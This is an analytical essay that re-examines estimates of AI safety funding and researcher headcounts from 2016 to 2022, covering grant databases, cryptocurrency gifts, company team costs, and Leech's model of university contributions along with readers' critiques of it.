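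If Todd's estimate of $40 million a year includes the grants to CSET and OpenAI, they account for most of it. Averaged over three years, CSET's $55 million adds $18.3 million a year and OpenAI's $30 million adds $10 million. Todd's figure falls to $21.7 million without the CSET grant and to $11.7 million without either, which is not far above Farquhar's $9.09 million for 2017. The comparison is inexact because Farquhar included company research and Todd did not, but it suggests that funding for ordinary AI safety groups grew much less between 2017 and 2019 than a jump from $9 million to $40 million implies.

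Even if both grants belong in the total, the 2019 estimate needs a smaller correction. It averages both grants over three years, but CSET's grant lasted five years and only OpenAI's lasted three. CSET should therefore contribute $11 million a year instead of $18.3 million, and that change alone lowers the 2019 estimate to $32.7 million.

The same post also gives a figure of $83 million for AI. Todd added the $40 million in grants to $43 million for the labour of about 430 people, valued at $100,000 each. Some of those people were living on the grants, so the total is not a measure of the field's spending.

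The $50 million in Hilton's 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours is for 2020 and has a weaker basis. The grant databases show only $19.6 million in awards for that year, or $30.6 million if the large grants are spread across years. The $50 million most likely comes from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The book came out in March 2020, so its range cannot be a count of what donors gave that year. Todd's $40 million, adjusted upward for growth, would also give about $50 million.

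Company research and individual donations could account for part of the difference between $30.6 million and $50 million, so $50 million may be about right as a total for all sources. But the estimates of $9 million for 2017, $40 million for 2019 and $50 million for 2020 are not directly comparable. The 2017 figure is a forecast of budgets that includes companies, the 2019 figure is an average of awards by EA donors, and the 2020 figure matches the top of a range whose highest value is five times its lowest.

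### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

Cryptocurrency prices rose steeply in 2021, and some holders gave part of their gains to AI safety organisations. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. FLI received a gift nominally worth $665 million, almost three times what all the funders in McAleese's series awarded for AI safety from 2016 to 2021.

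McAleese's first chart left out individual donations. The updated version adds a category for other donors, whose largest items include $15 million for MIRI and $25 million for FLI. If both belong in 2021, that year's total rises from $90.8 million to about $131 million. He does not count the $665 million gift, which would raise the total to nearly $800 million.

McAleese notes the omission without giving a reason, but leaving the gift out makes sense because it is an endowment that FLI can spend over decades on any of its causes, including nuclear weapons. Its cash value is also uncertain, since selling so much of a thinly traded coin drives down the price. One of his readers estimated yearly spending by assuming that FLI had more than $500 million and would spend a tenth of it each year. Another assumed that the coins would bring in $300 million to spend over ten years, or $30 million a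 year, but doubted that FLI would manage to give away that much. McAleese's own estimate of FLI's AI safety funding for 2024 is $5 million, less than 1% of the gift's nominal value.

The same applies to MIRI, on a smaller scale. A gift of $15.6 million was about eight times MIRI's budget for 2017, and MIRI could not have used it within the year. The gift gave MIRI years of financial security, but its size indicates almost nothing about how much research MIRI did in 2021. A consistent spending series would leave out both gifts and count what the two organisations later spent.

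### Growth under each treatment

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* includes the only formal test of growth. It fits a straight line to the foundation's yearly AI awards from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars, and finds an increase of $9.3 million a year. The year of award accounts for 42% of the variation. The p-value is 0.114, so if there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 11% of the time. A p-value is not the probability of a trend, so this result does not justify the author's roughly 90% confidence that giving had grown. The standard error of $4.9 million gives a 90% confidence interval for the slope from slightly below zero to about $19 million a year.

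The test had only seven points, with two grants to CSET near the end of the line, so it could hardly have been decisive. The line also predicted later donations poorly. Extended to 2025, it gives $105 million, whereas Manifund, a grant-making platform, lists the renamed foundation as donating $409 million that year.

The rise over the whole period is better supported than the regression suggests, because it does not depend on the three large grants. Without them, awards grew from $6.6 million in 2016 to $51.8 million in 2021. Excluding the CHAI grant as well, the 2021 total is still about $40 million.

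These ratios exaggerate the field's growth, though, because the series begins just as Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety and omits most of the money the field already had. A more cautious comparison is between the lowest row of the table and Farquhar's 2016 total of $6.56 million, which includes companies and individual donors. The row's figure for 2021 is $26.8 million, or about $23 million after removing CSET's smaller grant of January 2021 and spreading CHAI's grant over five years. That is more than three times Farquhar's total, even though the 2021 figure excludes company research.

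This comparison assumes that recipients began spending each grant in the year it was awarded. Many of the 2021 grants came late in the year, and Farquhar found that university teams needed months to start. If spending began a year after each award, every figure in the bottom row would move one year to the right, and the 2021 figure would be $10.9 million instead of $26.8 million. Commitments did increase greatly in 2021, but much of the spending probably took place in 2022 and later.

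Funding appears to have grown slowly in the middle of the period. With the three large grants left out and the others spread over three years, annual funding rose from $7.0 million in 2017 to $10.9 million in 2020, or about 16% a year. This fits the pattern of Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes. According to 80,000 Hours, that total had reached $200 million to $300 million a year by 2017, and Open Philanthropy then held it steady for several years to evaluate its progress and build up its staff.

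Farquhar expected a funding cliff when the FLI grants ended in 2018. Awards did fall sharply that year, to $4.3 million. But Open Philanthropy and the smaller funders had awarded $13.2 million in 2017, excluding OpenAI, while FLI's grantees stood to lose about $1.9 million a year. If a good part of the 2017 money lasted more than a year, the field as a whole did not face a cliff. A university group that had depended on FLI and got nothing from Open Philanthropy could still have lost its funding, which a yearly total would not show.

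## Counts of technical researchers made between 2016 and 2021

Headcounts of the AI safety field from 2016 to 2021 range from about 30 people to 778. They come from articles for general readers, lists of authors, a survey of effective altruists and an annual slide deck about the AI industry. Grants to AI safety groups, which rose several-fold over the same period, do not show how many people did the work.

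### Round numbers for 2017 and after

In 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of AI safety, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He gave no method, but the estimate shares a footnote with his figure of $9 million for that year's spending, so he may have based it on Farquhar's budgets.

The two figures are consistent. Farquhar's forecast for 2017 included about seven company researchers at $300,000 each. If there were 100 people in all, the remaining $7 million would average about $75,000 for each of the other 93, which is plausible for a mix of nonprofit researchers, doctoral students and support staff.

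It is less clear whom Wiblin counted. Work on "how to make AI safe" sounds like technical research, but he also describes the same people as "directly working on the problem". His profile treats strategy research as one of the main ways to do that. He also notes that around half the staff of a research organisation do other jobs, such as accounting or running events. If his estimate includes these staff, it implies fewer than 50 researchers.

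In a 2022 Twitter thread, which McAleese summarises, Wiblin's colleague Todd put the number of technical researchers at about 100 and said it had been about 30 in 2017, lower than Wiblin's figure for that year. Todd wrote the thread from memory, and a low number suited his argument that the field was not saturated.

Still, a count of 30 technical researchers is plausible. MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had 12 or 13 at the end of 2016, which leaves 17 or 18 for FHI, CHAI, other university groups and new hires. Farquhar forecast spending of $5.66 million on technical research in 2017, or $3.56 million without the companies. Divided among 23 people, the latter is about $155,000 each, including overheads. MIRI spent more than $200,000 for each of its nine or so researchers. The figure of 30 has to exclude most of the professors and students with small FLI grants, who worked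 on AI safety only part of the time.

In *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, the news site Vox put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 50. McAleese dates this figure to 2020, but the article's web address, as linked in an EA Handbook (2020) entry of the same name, contains the date 21 December 2018. Vox could have revised the text without changing the address, so the figure may describe any time from late 2018 to 2020.

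The field's growth rate depends on whether it reached 50 researchers at the end of 2018 or in 2020. If there were 30 researchers in 2017 and 50 at the end of 2018, the field grew by two-thirds in little more than a year. If it didn't reach 50 until 2020, it grew by an average of about 19% a year, and would then have had to double within a year to reach the 100 or so that other estimators found in 2021.

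Wiblin used 100 as an upper limit in 2017, and McAleese wrote in 2022 that 100 full-time researchers was still the "generally accepted order-of-magnitude estimate". A reader who compared only these figures would conclude that the field had not grown.

### Counting names

Some estimators started from lists of people. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, collected four such lists in 2020 for his comparison of the field with related work in universities, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. The lists overlap, so adding them up would count many people more than once, and none was designed to measure full-time research.

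| List | People | Wrongly included | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of Alignment Forum posts since late 2018 | 94 | Hobbyists and people with other jobs | Researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all |
| Authors in a literature review of 2019 | about 110 | Co-authors who mostly work on other subjects | Anyone who published nothing that year |
| AI Watch, an online directory | 778 | People who work on other existential risks, and people no longer active | Many who entered the field after 2018 |
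| 80,000 Hours' Google Group on AI safety | 400 | Students and others who have not started research | Most senior researchers |

The Alignment Forum is a website for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leech knew that 37 of its 94 authors were full-time. This is a minimum, because there may have been other full-time authors he did not know about, and it covers only people who post on the forum.

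McAleese's later analysis of the forum shows why its author count needs this sort of checking. He found that posts roughly follow Lotka's law, a pattern common in scientific publishing:

*Y* = *C* / *X*ⁿ

Here *Y* is the number of authors with *X* posts, *C* is the number with one post, and *n* is about 2.3 for the forum. For every 80 authors with one post, there are about 16 with two and six with three, so about 70% of authors have posted only once. McAleese used six months of data from 2022, so the share in Leech's longer period may have been lower. An author with one post could be a hobbyist or a full-time researcher who normally writes papers, and the forum's records do not show which.

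Adding forum authors to staff lists also counts some people twice. An early version of McAleese's 2022 estimate had separate entries for the Alignment Forum and for research organisations. A reader looked up who had written the year's top posts and found that four or five of them were already counted under their employers. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at MIRI. McAleese then researched each forum author and kept only those who did not work at an organisation on his list.

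The literature review, by a writer known as Larks, covers about 50 paper-sized pieces of work from 2019. Leech does not say how many authors each had. If the average was three, 110 people would share 150 author credits, and at least 70 of them would have only one. Some of these were surely full-time researchers with slow projects, but others probably helped with one safety paper and spent the rest of the year on something else. The review also omits people whose work stayed private, which matters for MIRI because it kept much of its research unpublished.

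The AI Watch number is by far the worst guide to the field's size. Issa Rice built the directory to record people and organisations connected with AI safety, and Leech gives its 778 entries only as a raw count with "lots of false positives". Its last big update had been in 2018. A directory that keeps people after they leave will also tend to grow when the field does not, so even regular totals would be poor evidence of growth. Someone would need to remove the entries that don't belong, and the resulting count would depend on that person's judgement.

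Leech also attempted a full headcount, organisation by organisation, and got about 300. Two years later, readers disputed the figures in the comments on a post by tlevin (2022), *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*. Leech had listed 40 people at MIRI, whose research page showed nine, and 41 at CHAI, where one reader counted 24 staff in total, including visiting fellows and assistants. Leech had also listed 34 at FHI, where the same reader counted 59 staff, many of them philosophers and biosecurity researchers, with only four in the AI safety research group.

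Some of the gap arose because the reader was comparing a count from 2020 with staff lists from 2022, and Leech said that both FHI and MIRI had declined since his count. People with connections to MIRI had also told him that its team page was far from complete. He had counted CHAI's doctoral students, which is reasonable for a headcount but too generous for a count of full-time staff. His FHI figure is harder to defend because it included research scholars in a programme that he had wrongly expected to grow.

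The 300 also included strategy and policy people, whom Leech estimated at about half of the field, which leaves about 150 technical researchers. Replacing his entries for MIRI, CHAI, FHI and AI Impacts with the readers' figures (nine, 24, four and about four) would cut the total to about 220, and half of that is about 110. This second calculation probably removes some of FHI's governance researchers twice, so the true number under Leech's broad definition may be between 110 and 150. The number of full-time equivalents would be lower still, because the count includes students and people with several projects.

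### 430 people in a survey

The 2019 EA Survey gives a much higher number. It asked people in the effective altruism movement which problems they were working on and how engaged they were with the movement, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that 2,357 people were similar to the most engaged respondents, including people who had not taken the survey. He found that AI made up 18% of the answers about current work, multiplied the two, and got 430 people. (Exactly 18% would give 424, so he presumably used an unrounded share.)

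The 18% behind the figure of 430 is a share of answers, not people, so the 430 is neither a headcount nor a full-time equivalent. Respondents could name several problems, and Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. Suppose one person works only on AI and another divides their time between animal welfare, global poverty and movement building. AI gets one of the four answers, or 25%, although it takes up half the pair's working time. If people who work mainly on something else also name AI, the error goes the other way and the share overstates the time spent on AI.

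In October 2021 Todd corrected his description of the 2,357 people, whom he had placed at engagement level 5. The figure covered levels 4 and 5 together, but he had taken the 18% from level 5 alone. Using the level 5 share for both levels probably has little effect on the result, because he had checked the level 4 answers and found them very similar. However, the correction means the 430 people are less committed on average than he had first thought. The body of his article still assigns 2,300 people to level 5 and gives 6,500 for levels 4 and 5 combined. Applying the 18% to the larger number would give nearly 1,200 people working on AI.

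The survey's figure of 430 is several times the researcher counts mainly because the survey asked about problems, not jobs. An office manager at MIRI, a policy analyst and a part-time volunteer could all truthfully answer that they worked on AI. If half of the 430 were in support roles, as Wiblin suggests for research organisations, there would be about 215 researchers. If half of those did strategy and policy work, as Leech thought, about 110 would be technical researchers, many of them part-time. Both fractions are guesses taken from other estimates, but they show that the survey and the lower counts can be consistent.

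The survey's figure of 430 also leaves out people such as machine-learning researchers who worked on AI safety but took no part in effective altruism.

McAleese cites a similar figure for 2021, with about 450 people working on AI safety out of about 2,000 highly engaged members of the movement. The difference of 20 people from the 2019 figure is not evidence of growth, because the two totals cover different numbers of people. The 450 may even be based on the 2019 answers, since the 2020 survey did not ask about current work.

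### The State of AI Report

In October 2021, the *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021), an annual slide deck by two technology investors, also counted researchers by organisation. Its summary gives a figure of fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs, and a later slide gives fewer than 100 researchers working on alignment at seven leading organisations.

The difference is most likely due to the seven organisations including university groups. The chart on the slide uses different colours for industry and academic labs, so the companies could have had fewer than 50 researchers and the universities most of the rest. Students or part-timers may also account for some of the gap, since the word "full-time" appears only in the summary. The subject cannot explain the gap, because the slide covers only long-term alignment while the summary covers AI safety in general,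 which on its own should make the summary's figure larger.

Hogarth and Benaich based these numbers on their own research and also calculated alignment researchers as a share of each organisation's staff. The highest share was 42%, at Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded that year. An academic centre labelled HCAI, presumably CHAI, came second with 36%. Counting everyone at Anthropic as a safety researcher would therefore more than double the true figure for that company.

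The count leaves out small groups and independent researchers. The slides mention some of the small groups separately, including the Alignment Research Center, David Krueger's new group at Cambridge and Redwood Research, a nonprofit with ten people. McAleese's list of earlier estimates seems to include the same figure, but as a total for everyone working full-time on technical alignment in 2021. Because the figure covers only seven organisations, it is too low as a worldwide total, though perhaps not by much.

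Benaich and Hogarth (2022), in *State of AI Report 2022*, reported an estimated 300 safety researchers at large AI labs, compared with under 100 in the previous edition. In the slide deck, State of AI (2022), however, the 300 are researchers working full-time on AI safety, with no limit on where they work, and the same slide lists new nonprofits among the signs of growth. Hilton had published the same number that year as an estimate for the whole field, including governance and advocacy.

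Other counts also make 300 at the large labs hard to believe. McAleese's figures for 2022 come to about 55 technical researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that all organisations together had only about 600.

Most of the increase of 200 or more probably came from including independent researchers, small groups and a wider range of work that the 2021 slide had left out. In McAleese's figures, the three companies had 55 researchers, only slightly more than the "fewer than 50" of the year before. Six technical groups founded in 2022 had about 40 people, some of whom probably came from older groups. Together these changes explain about 50 of the extra researchers, or a quarter of the increase. Hiring at universities and existing nonprofits would add to that, but no count shows by how much.

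The slide's other evidence of growth is that over 750 people took part in an online course on AI safety. This is a sign of interest, and perhaps of future hiring, but few participants would have counted as full-time researchers in 2022.

### From about 30 to about 100

Todd got his 2022 figure of 100 by multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each. He later said the thread had missed the last year of growth, so the figure is closer to the number for 2021. It is reasonably consistent with the State of AI Report, which covers seven organisations, once Redwood and the other small groups are added.

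An increase from 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2021 would mean average growth of about 35% a year. But both numbers come from one person's memory, and an error in the first greatly affects the rate. If there were 45 full-time technical researchers in 2017, which Wiblin's upper limit allows, growth was about 22% a year.

The evidence for an increase at the companies is stronger. By Farquhar's estimates, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had the equivalent of just over five full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. The 2021 figure for the major labs is an upper limit of 50, but even 20 people would be nearly four times as many. Some of the researchers at the labs in 2021 had come from nonprofits and universities, though, and the founding of Anthropic mostly moved people from one company to another.

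## Company salaries and university research outside the core count

The grant databases leave out safety researchers employed by DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as university researchers whose ordinary work on AI might help with catastrophic risk. Including the companies adds a few dozen people and, for 2021, perhaps $6 million to $27 million in spending. Including the universities could add almost nothing or more than the rest of the field combined, depending on how much of their research is relevant.

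### What a company team costs

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* works out company spending from staff numbers. McAleese's formula is:

annual cost = size of the safety team × median gross salary × 2

Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to a salary, and offices, travel, events and computing add more. McAleese based the factor of 2 on the tax returns of two nonprofits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. Using MIRI's ratio for every company would cut the final total by a fifth, and using Redwood's would raise it by about two-thirds.

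His estimates for 2023 are as follows.

| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Total ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |
| All four | | | | 32 (range 19–54) |

The low ends of the four ranges add up to $11.9 million and the high ends to $72.5 million. The range for the total is narrower because McAleese used Guesstimate, a tool that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, and the values for all four companies are rarely at the same extreme in one draw. Anthropic's cost per person does not follow the formula, which would give $720,000 (twice $360,000). Correcting it would add about $3 million at the middle of the team's range, which is small compared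 with the uncertainty about the team's size.

The meaning of the $32 million is less clear. McAleese describes it as the cost of funding these teams if the companies were nonprofits, but he uses company salaries, which few nonprofits would pay. The midpoints of his four team sizes add up to 60 people, so the total is about $530,000 per person. MIRI spent a little over $200,000 per researcher in 2017, and at that rate the same 60 people would cost about $12 million. McAleese thinks $32 million is probably too low, because a company like OpenAI is likely to spend much more on computing than Redwood does. Computing costs matter for estimating what the companies actually spent, but less for comparing the number of researchers.

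### Carrying the estimate back to 2021

OpenAI is the easiest company to work out for 2021, because *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, an August 2022 post by one of its employees, gives team sizes. At the end of 2020 the main alignment team had seven members, not counting the people who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network). At McAleese's salary for OpenAI, the cost of that team is:

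7 × $290,000 × 2 = $4.06 million a year

Farquhar's entry for OpenAI in 2016 was $0.45 million, so measured spending rose about ninefold. The number of people rose less than fivefold, from 1.5 to seven, and the rest of the increase comes from replacing his assumed $300,000 per researcher with $580,000. At the old rate, the seven would have cost $2.1 million.

The team also grew during 2021. By August 2022 the company had about 30 alignment researchers. If it hired steadily between the two counts, it had about 14 in the middle of 2021, who would cost $8.1 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, because the 30 include people who worked on making OpenAI's current products behave as intended, and the earlier count of seven may have covered a narrower group. McAleese's range of five to 20 for OpenAI in 2023 is lower than the employee's count of 30 for the year before, so either his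 estimate was too low or he would have left out some of the 30.

There are stronger reasons not to use the $32 million figure for 2021. Conjecture did not exist until 2022. Anthropic opened in 2021, and in March 2022 its president, Daniela Amodei, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* that it had about 35 people, including operations and policy staff. McAleese gives it 164 employees in 2023. In October 2021 the State of AI Report put alignment researchers at 42% of Anthropic's staff. If that share still held in March 2022, the company had about 15 alignment researchers, compared with 25 at the middle of McAleese's range for 2023. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, so an estimate that used both companies' 2023 teams for 2020 would count some people twice.

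A rough total for 2021 has to start from the State of AI Report's figure of fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers at the major labs. If there were between 20 and 50, they would have cost between $6 million (20 at $300,000 each) and about $27 million (50 at $530,000 each). Grant spending that year was roughly $25 million to $50 million, so including the companies could raise the total by about an eighth or could double it.

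### Leech's model of university research

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (July 2020), Leech tried to estimate how much university research Farquhar's survey had left out, such as work on verification. He defined AI safety as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The researcher's intentions do not matter under this definition, so someone who makes image recognition harder to fool could be contributing without ever having thought about AGI.

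The argument depends on what Leech calls the mid-term safety hypothesis. Its weak form is that at least some work on current systems will carry over directly to aligning AGI. A still weaker form is that the work will help somehow, for example by training future researchers or by giving sceptics concrete examples of AI systems that follow their instructions literally but defeat their purpose. Transparency research, the study of how to show people what a system has learned, may be the best example of overlap. Universities were doing a great deal of it, and six of the 11 proposals for aligning AGI in a recent summary relied on it.

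Leech started with a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He multiplied it by a relevant share, *SR*:

*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

- *C* is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable.
- *S* is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of current systems.
- *CS* is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
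- *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

The first term covers capabilities researchers whose work happens to be useful for safety, and the second covers people who work on the safety of current systems. Both terms contain *SL*, so the model gives a by-product of capabilities research the same chance of helping with AGI as research designed to make a system safer. That seems to give capabilities research too much credit.

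Leech then discounted the result by 80%, so five academics doing relevant work count as much as one person working directly on AGI safety. He meant the discount to be harsh. University researchers have paperwork to do and papers to publish quickly, and Leech thought they were under pressure to conform and to play down the harms of their work. He ignored the advantages of universities, such as experienced supervisors, influence on policy and access to government money. He also left out every other discipline and all company research, which produced about a tenth as many papers as academic AI research. To avoid double counting, he counted university groups like CHAI and FHI as part of the core field.

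Here is an example with illustrative values, which are not Leech's own. Suppose that 90% of AI research aims at capabilities and 5% at short-term safety, and that both overlaps are 10%. The relevant share is then:

*SR* = (0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014

1.4% of 90,000 academics is 1,260 people, and the 80% discount leaves the equivalent of 252. Almost two-thirds of them come from capabilities research. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

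| Assumptions | Relevant share | Academics | Equivalent after discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.4% | 1,260 | 252 |
| *CS* halved to 5% | 0.95% | 855 | 171 |
| *SL* halved to 5% | 0.7% | 630 | 126 |
| Both halved | 0.475% | 428 | 86 |

Halving *SL* halves the answer, because it multiplies everything else. Halving *CS* reduces it by about a third in this example, and would reduce it more if fewer people worked on short-term safety. The size of the academic field matters far less. The starting result is 235 with Leech's lowest figure for that size and 288 with the highest.

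Nobody has measured either overlap. One reader, who was introducing AI systems into hospital radiology clinics, thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the systems work. If so, *SL* for that subject could hardly be above 10% and might be close to zero. It could be higher for other subjects, but Leech did not know how to weight them.

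The model counts people rather than full-time equivalents (FTE), so the 252 would be even lower in a strict comparison with the staff of MIRI or Redwood. Hilton later adapted the model for his own count and got a 90% interval of 125 to 1,848 FTE for technical work.

Leech was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but had low confidence in his numbers. He concluded that this contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as the core field's, though the interval around his estimate was very wide, with a lower end close to zero.

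### Does work aimed at other problems help?

Buck Shlegeris, later a co-founder of Redwood Research, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought that alignment probably needs people who focus on it, and that researchers with other goals will probably not help much with the core problems. He proposed setting the discount by first judging how much useful work each side had produced. He judged that the core field had done about 70% of it, which he thought implied a discount much larger than 80%.

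The implied discount depends on the other terms in the model. Leech put the core field at about 300 people. If they did 70% of the useful work, the academics did as much as another 129 people. Spread over the 1,260 academics in the example, that is about a tenth of a person each, or a 90% discount. Halving *SL* leaves 630 relevant academics, each worth about a fifth of a person, and the discount is 80% again. Shlegeris and Leech could therefore agree about the discount and still disagree about the overlap. Someone who expects most academic work to be useless for AGI could also mistakenly count that belief twice, by both lowering *SL* and raising the discount.

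Even on Shlegeris's estimate that the core field did 70% of the useful work, academics did the other 30%, or more than two-fifths as much as the core field. For a core field of 300, that is equivalent to about 129 more people. Under the simple model in which a newcomer's value is proportional to 1/*N*, counting them would reduce the value of joining by 30%. That is a much smaller correction than Leech had in mind, but few of the other adjustments to these headcounts are as large.

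Shlegeris also questioned the evidence from past research. To show that universities had produced useful ideas, Leech had listed nine examples from about two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. But Leech also wrote that two pieces of work in a 2019 review of the core field seemed more significant than any of the nine. One was an analysis of how a trained system might come to pursue its own goals. Shlegeris pointed out that this hardly fitted the claim that universities and the core field were about equally productive.

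Leech replied that the nine were only those he had happened to come across, and that finding so many with his shallow knowledge of AI suggested there were others. This is weak evidence, because he did not say how many he would have expected to find if universities had contributed little. He agreed that weighting work by its value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone knew of a review that did so. He also identified another disagreement, over how well general AI research skills carry over to alignment, and said his model had tacitly assumed they do so fairly well.

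Leech and Shlegeris also disagreed about supervisors. Leech counted experienced academics as an advantage because the core field had too few people able to train juniors. Shlegeris had the impression that most doctoral students working on safety had advisers with little insight into long-term alignment, so seniority alone would not help.

Another reader, signing as Vojta, doubted the discount for a different reason. He asked how much less useful research becomes if the researcher has never heard of existential risk from AI. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. In the example, those discounts leave the equivalent of 1,134 and 25 people respectively. He did not think a large discount was a reason to ignore universities, because if motives matter that much, persuading academics to work on the problem for the right reasons would bring huge gains.

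A larger problem, to my mind the hardest for any headcount to deal with, would be work that helps safety and capabilities at once.

 

One reader argued that nearly all research in the core field advances safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream AI research is neutral or advances capabilities more. Leech's formula adds the safety benefit of capabilities work but does not subtract the harm. He acknowledges that one more academic will probably do more for capabilities than for alignment.

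The formula also treats all relevant work as interchangeable. Another reader objected that some parts of the problem complement one another, so a lot of research on making systems reliable cannot make up for too little on giving them the right goals. Leech accepted this and said he had not meant that direct work was unnecessary.

Leech weakened his own conclusion by overstating the staff of some organizations in his core headcount, such as counting 41 people at CHAI instead of 24. The 252 academic equivalents in the example are 84% of a core field of 300, but 115% of the roughly 220 left after the readers' corrections.

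### Adjacent work in other fields

Todd accepted Leech's central point but said it applies to most of the problems that 80,000 Hours compares. Biomedical research, for instance, helps to slow ageing, though little of it has that aim. Adjacent work should lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets more of it than other causes do. Todd thought the adjustment for adjacent work would be largest for causes that look very small, so AI safety might fall in priority relative to climate change but perhaps not relative to research on how to set global priorities. Another reader said it would be strange to call animal welfare well resourced because so many academics study animals.

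80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect work out of its neglectedness scores and accounts for it under solvability, which measures how much progress extra direct effort would bring. If most progress on a problem comes from indirect work, doubling the direct work will speed it up less. This approach is consistent as long as whoever scores solvability makes the adjustment. Headcounts of the field were usually quoted on their own, without that adjustment.

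Leech agreed that a uniform effect would leave the ranking of causes unchanged, but replied that people planning a career in AI safety also need to know the absolute level. If thousands of able academics are about to take up the problem, a newcomer is easier to replace and the problem may be solved sooner. He did not think his estimate changed the priority of AI safety much, since even the larger field was tiny compared with investment in capabilities. Looking back on the post and the replies, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

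He had also expected universities to do more over time, and thought they might eventually surpass the core field. One of his critics found it plausible that industry would get involved and academia never would, a guess that has held up better so far. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies and well-resourced nonprofits now do a growing share of safety research that universities might once have done. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the specialist field has meanwhile grown to about 1,100 FTE.

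Leech estimated the academic contribution for only one year, so his model cannot show whether it grew between 2016 and 2021. Applying that year's share of safety-relevant research to other years would make the estimate grow in step with academic AI research, whether or not safety-relevant work had grown.

### Academic money

McAleese made a yearly estimate for academic research that EA funders do not pay for, such as a government-funded doctorate on AI safety. His lower estimate, $220,000, includes only academics connected with EA. His upper estimate, $64 million, also includes contributions from other academics. Including those other academics accounts for almost all of the difference. The upper estimate is about 290 times the lower one, whereas for the companies it is less than three times the lower one.

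His best guess was about $1 million a year, near the bottom of the range. He was fairly sure that most of the well-known university groups, including CHAI, got their money from funders like Open Philanthropy, so the grant databases already include it. He raised the figure to $11 million for 2023 because the US National Science Foundation had announced a safety research programme worth $10 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million, so adding the whole programme to a total that includes Open Philanthropy's grants would count that $5 million twice. The programme came too late to affect any estimate for 2016 to 2021.

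McAleese also left out the cost of teaching mathematics and computer science to future safety researchers, which keeps the academic figure small. The donor totals, however, include some training, because the LTFF pays people to study before they start research. A strict comparison would include training in both figures or in neither.

Leech's discount also complicates estimates of spending. If each of the 1,260 academics in the example cost $100,000 a year, universities would be spending $126 million on relevant work, about twice McAleese's upper estimate. Counting only the 252 equivalents gives $25 million, which is roughly what the same amount of useful work would cost if people working directly on AGI safety did it at the same salary.

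## The 2022 headcounts and what they imply for earlier years

The two most detailed counts of the field are for 2022, the year after this period ends. In September 2022 McAleese published a list of organisations that together had 277 technical researchers, and in January 2023 Hilton combined three estimates into a total of about 400 people, including those in governance. To get figures for earlier years, McAleese assumed a pattern of growth for each organisation and worked back to the year it opened. In 2025 he redid the calculation with a different pattern, and his estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from about 25 to about 108.

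### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese estimated the number of full-time equivalents at 21 organisations and university groups, and added a row for everyone else. He trusted an organisation's own staff page most. If that wasn't available, he asked people who worked there, counted the people credited on its publications, or looked at LinkedIn.

| | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 80 | 15–150 |
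| CHAI | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| 17 smaller groups | 117 | 64–208 |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 |

The row for everyone else covers independent researchers, students writing theses on AI safety and people in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Hilton did not count trainees, so he would have excluded some of the people in this row. Without the whole row, McAleese's total is 197, which is within the range of 100 to 200 technical researchers that another 2022 post had estimated.

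The range of 99 to 558 is wider than it needs to be. McAleese added up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds, which is right only if his estimates were all too high or all too low. If the errors were independent, many of them would cancel. The range would then be about 203 to 374, calculated by squaring the distance from each estimate to its bound, adding the squares and taking the square root. That is probably too narrow, because McAleese applied the same definition to every group, and anyone with a stricter definition would lower nearly every estimate.

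The estimates for OpenAI show how much the definition matters. McAleese put the number of technical researchers there at 20. One commenter thought the team working on long-term alignment had probably been only five to ten people before the company set up its larger Superalignment team in 2023. The OpenAI employee who described its teams in August 2022 counted about 30 alignment researchers.

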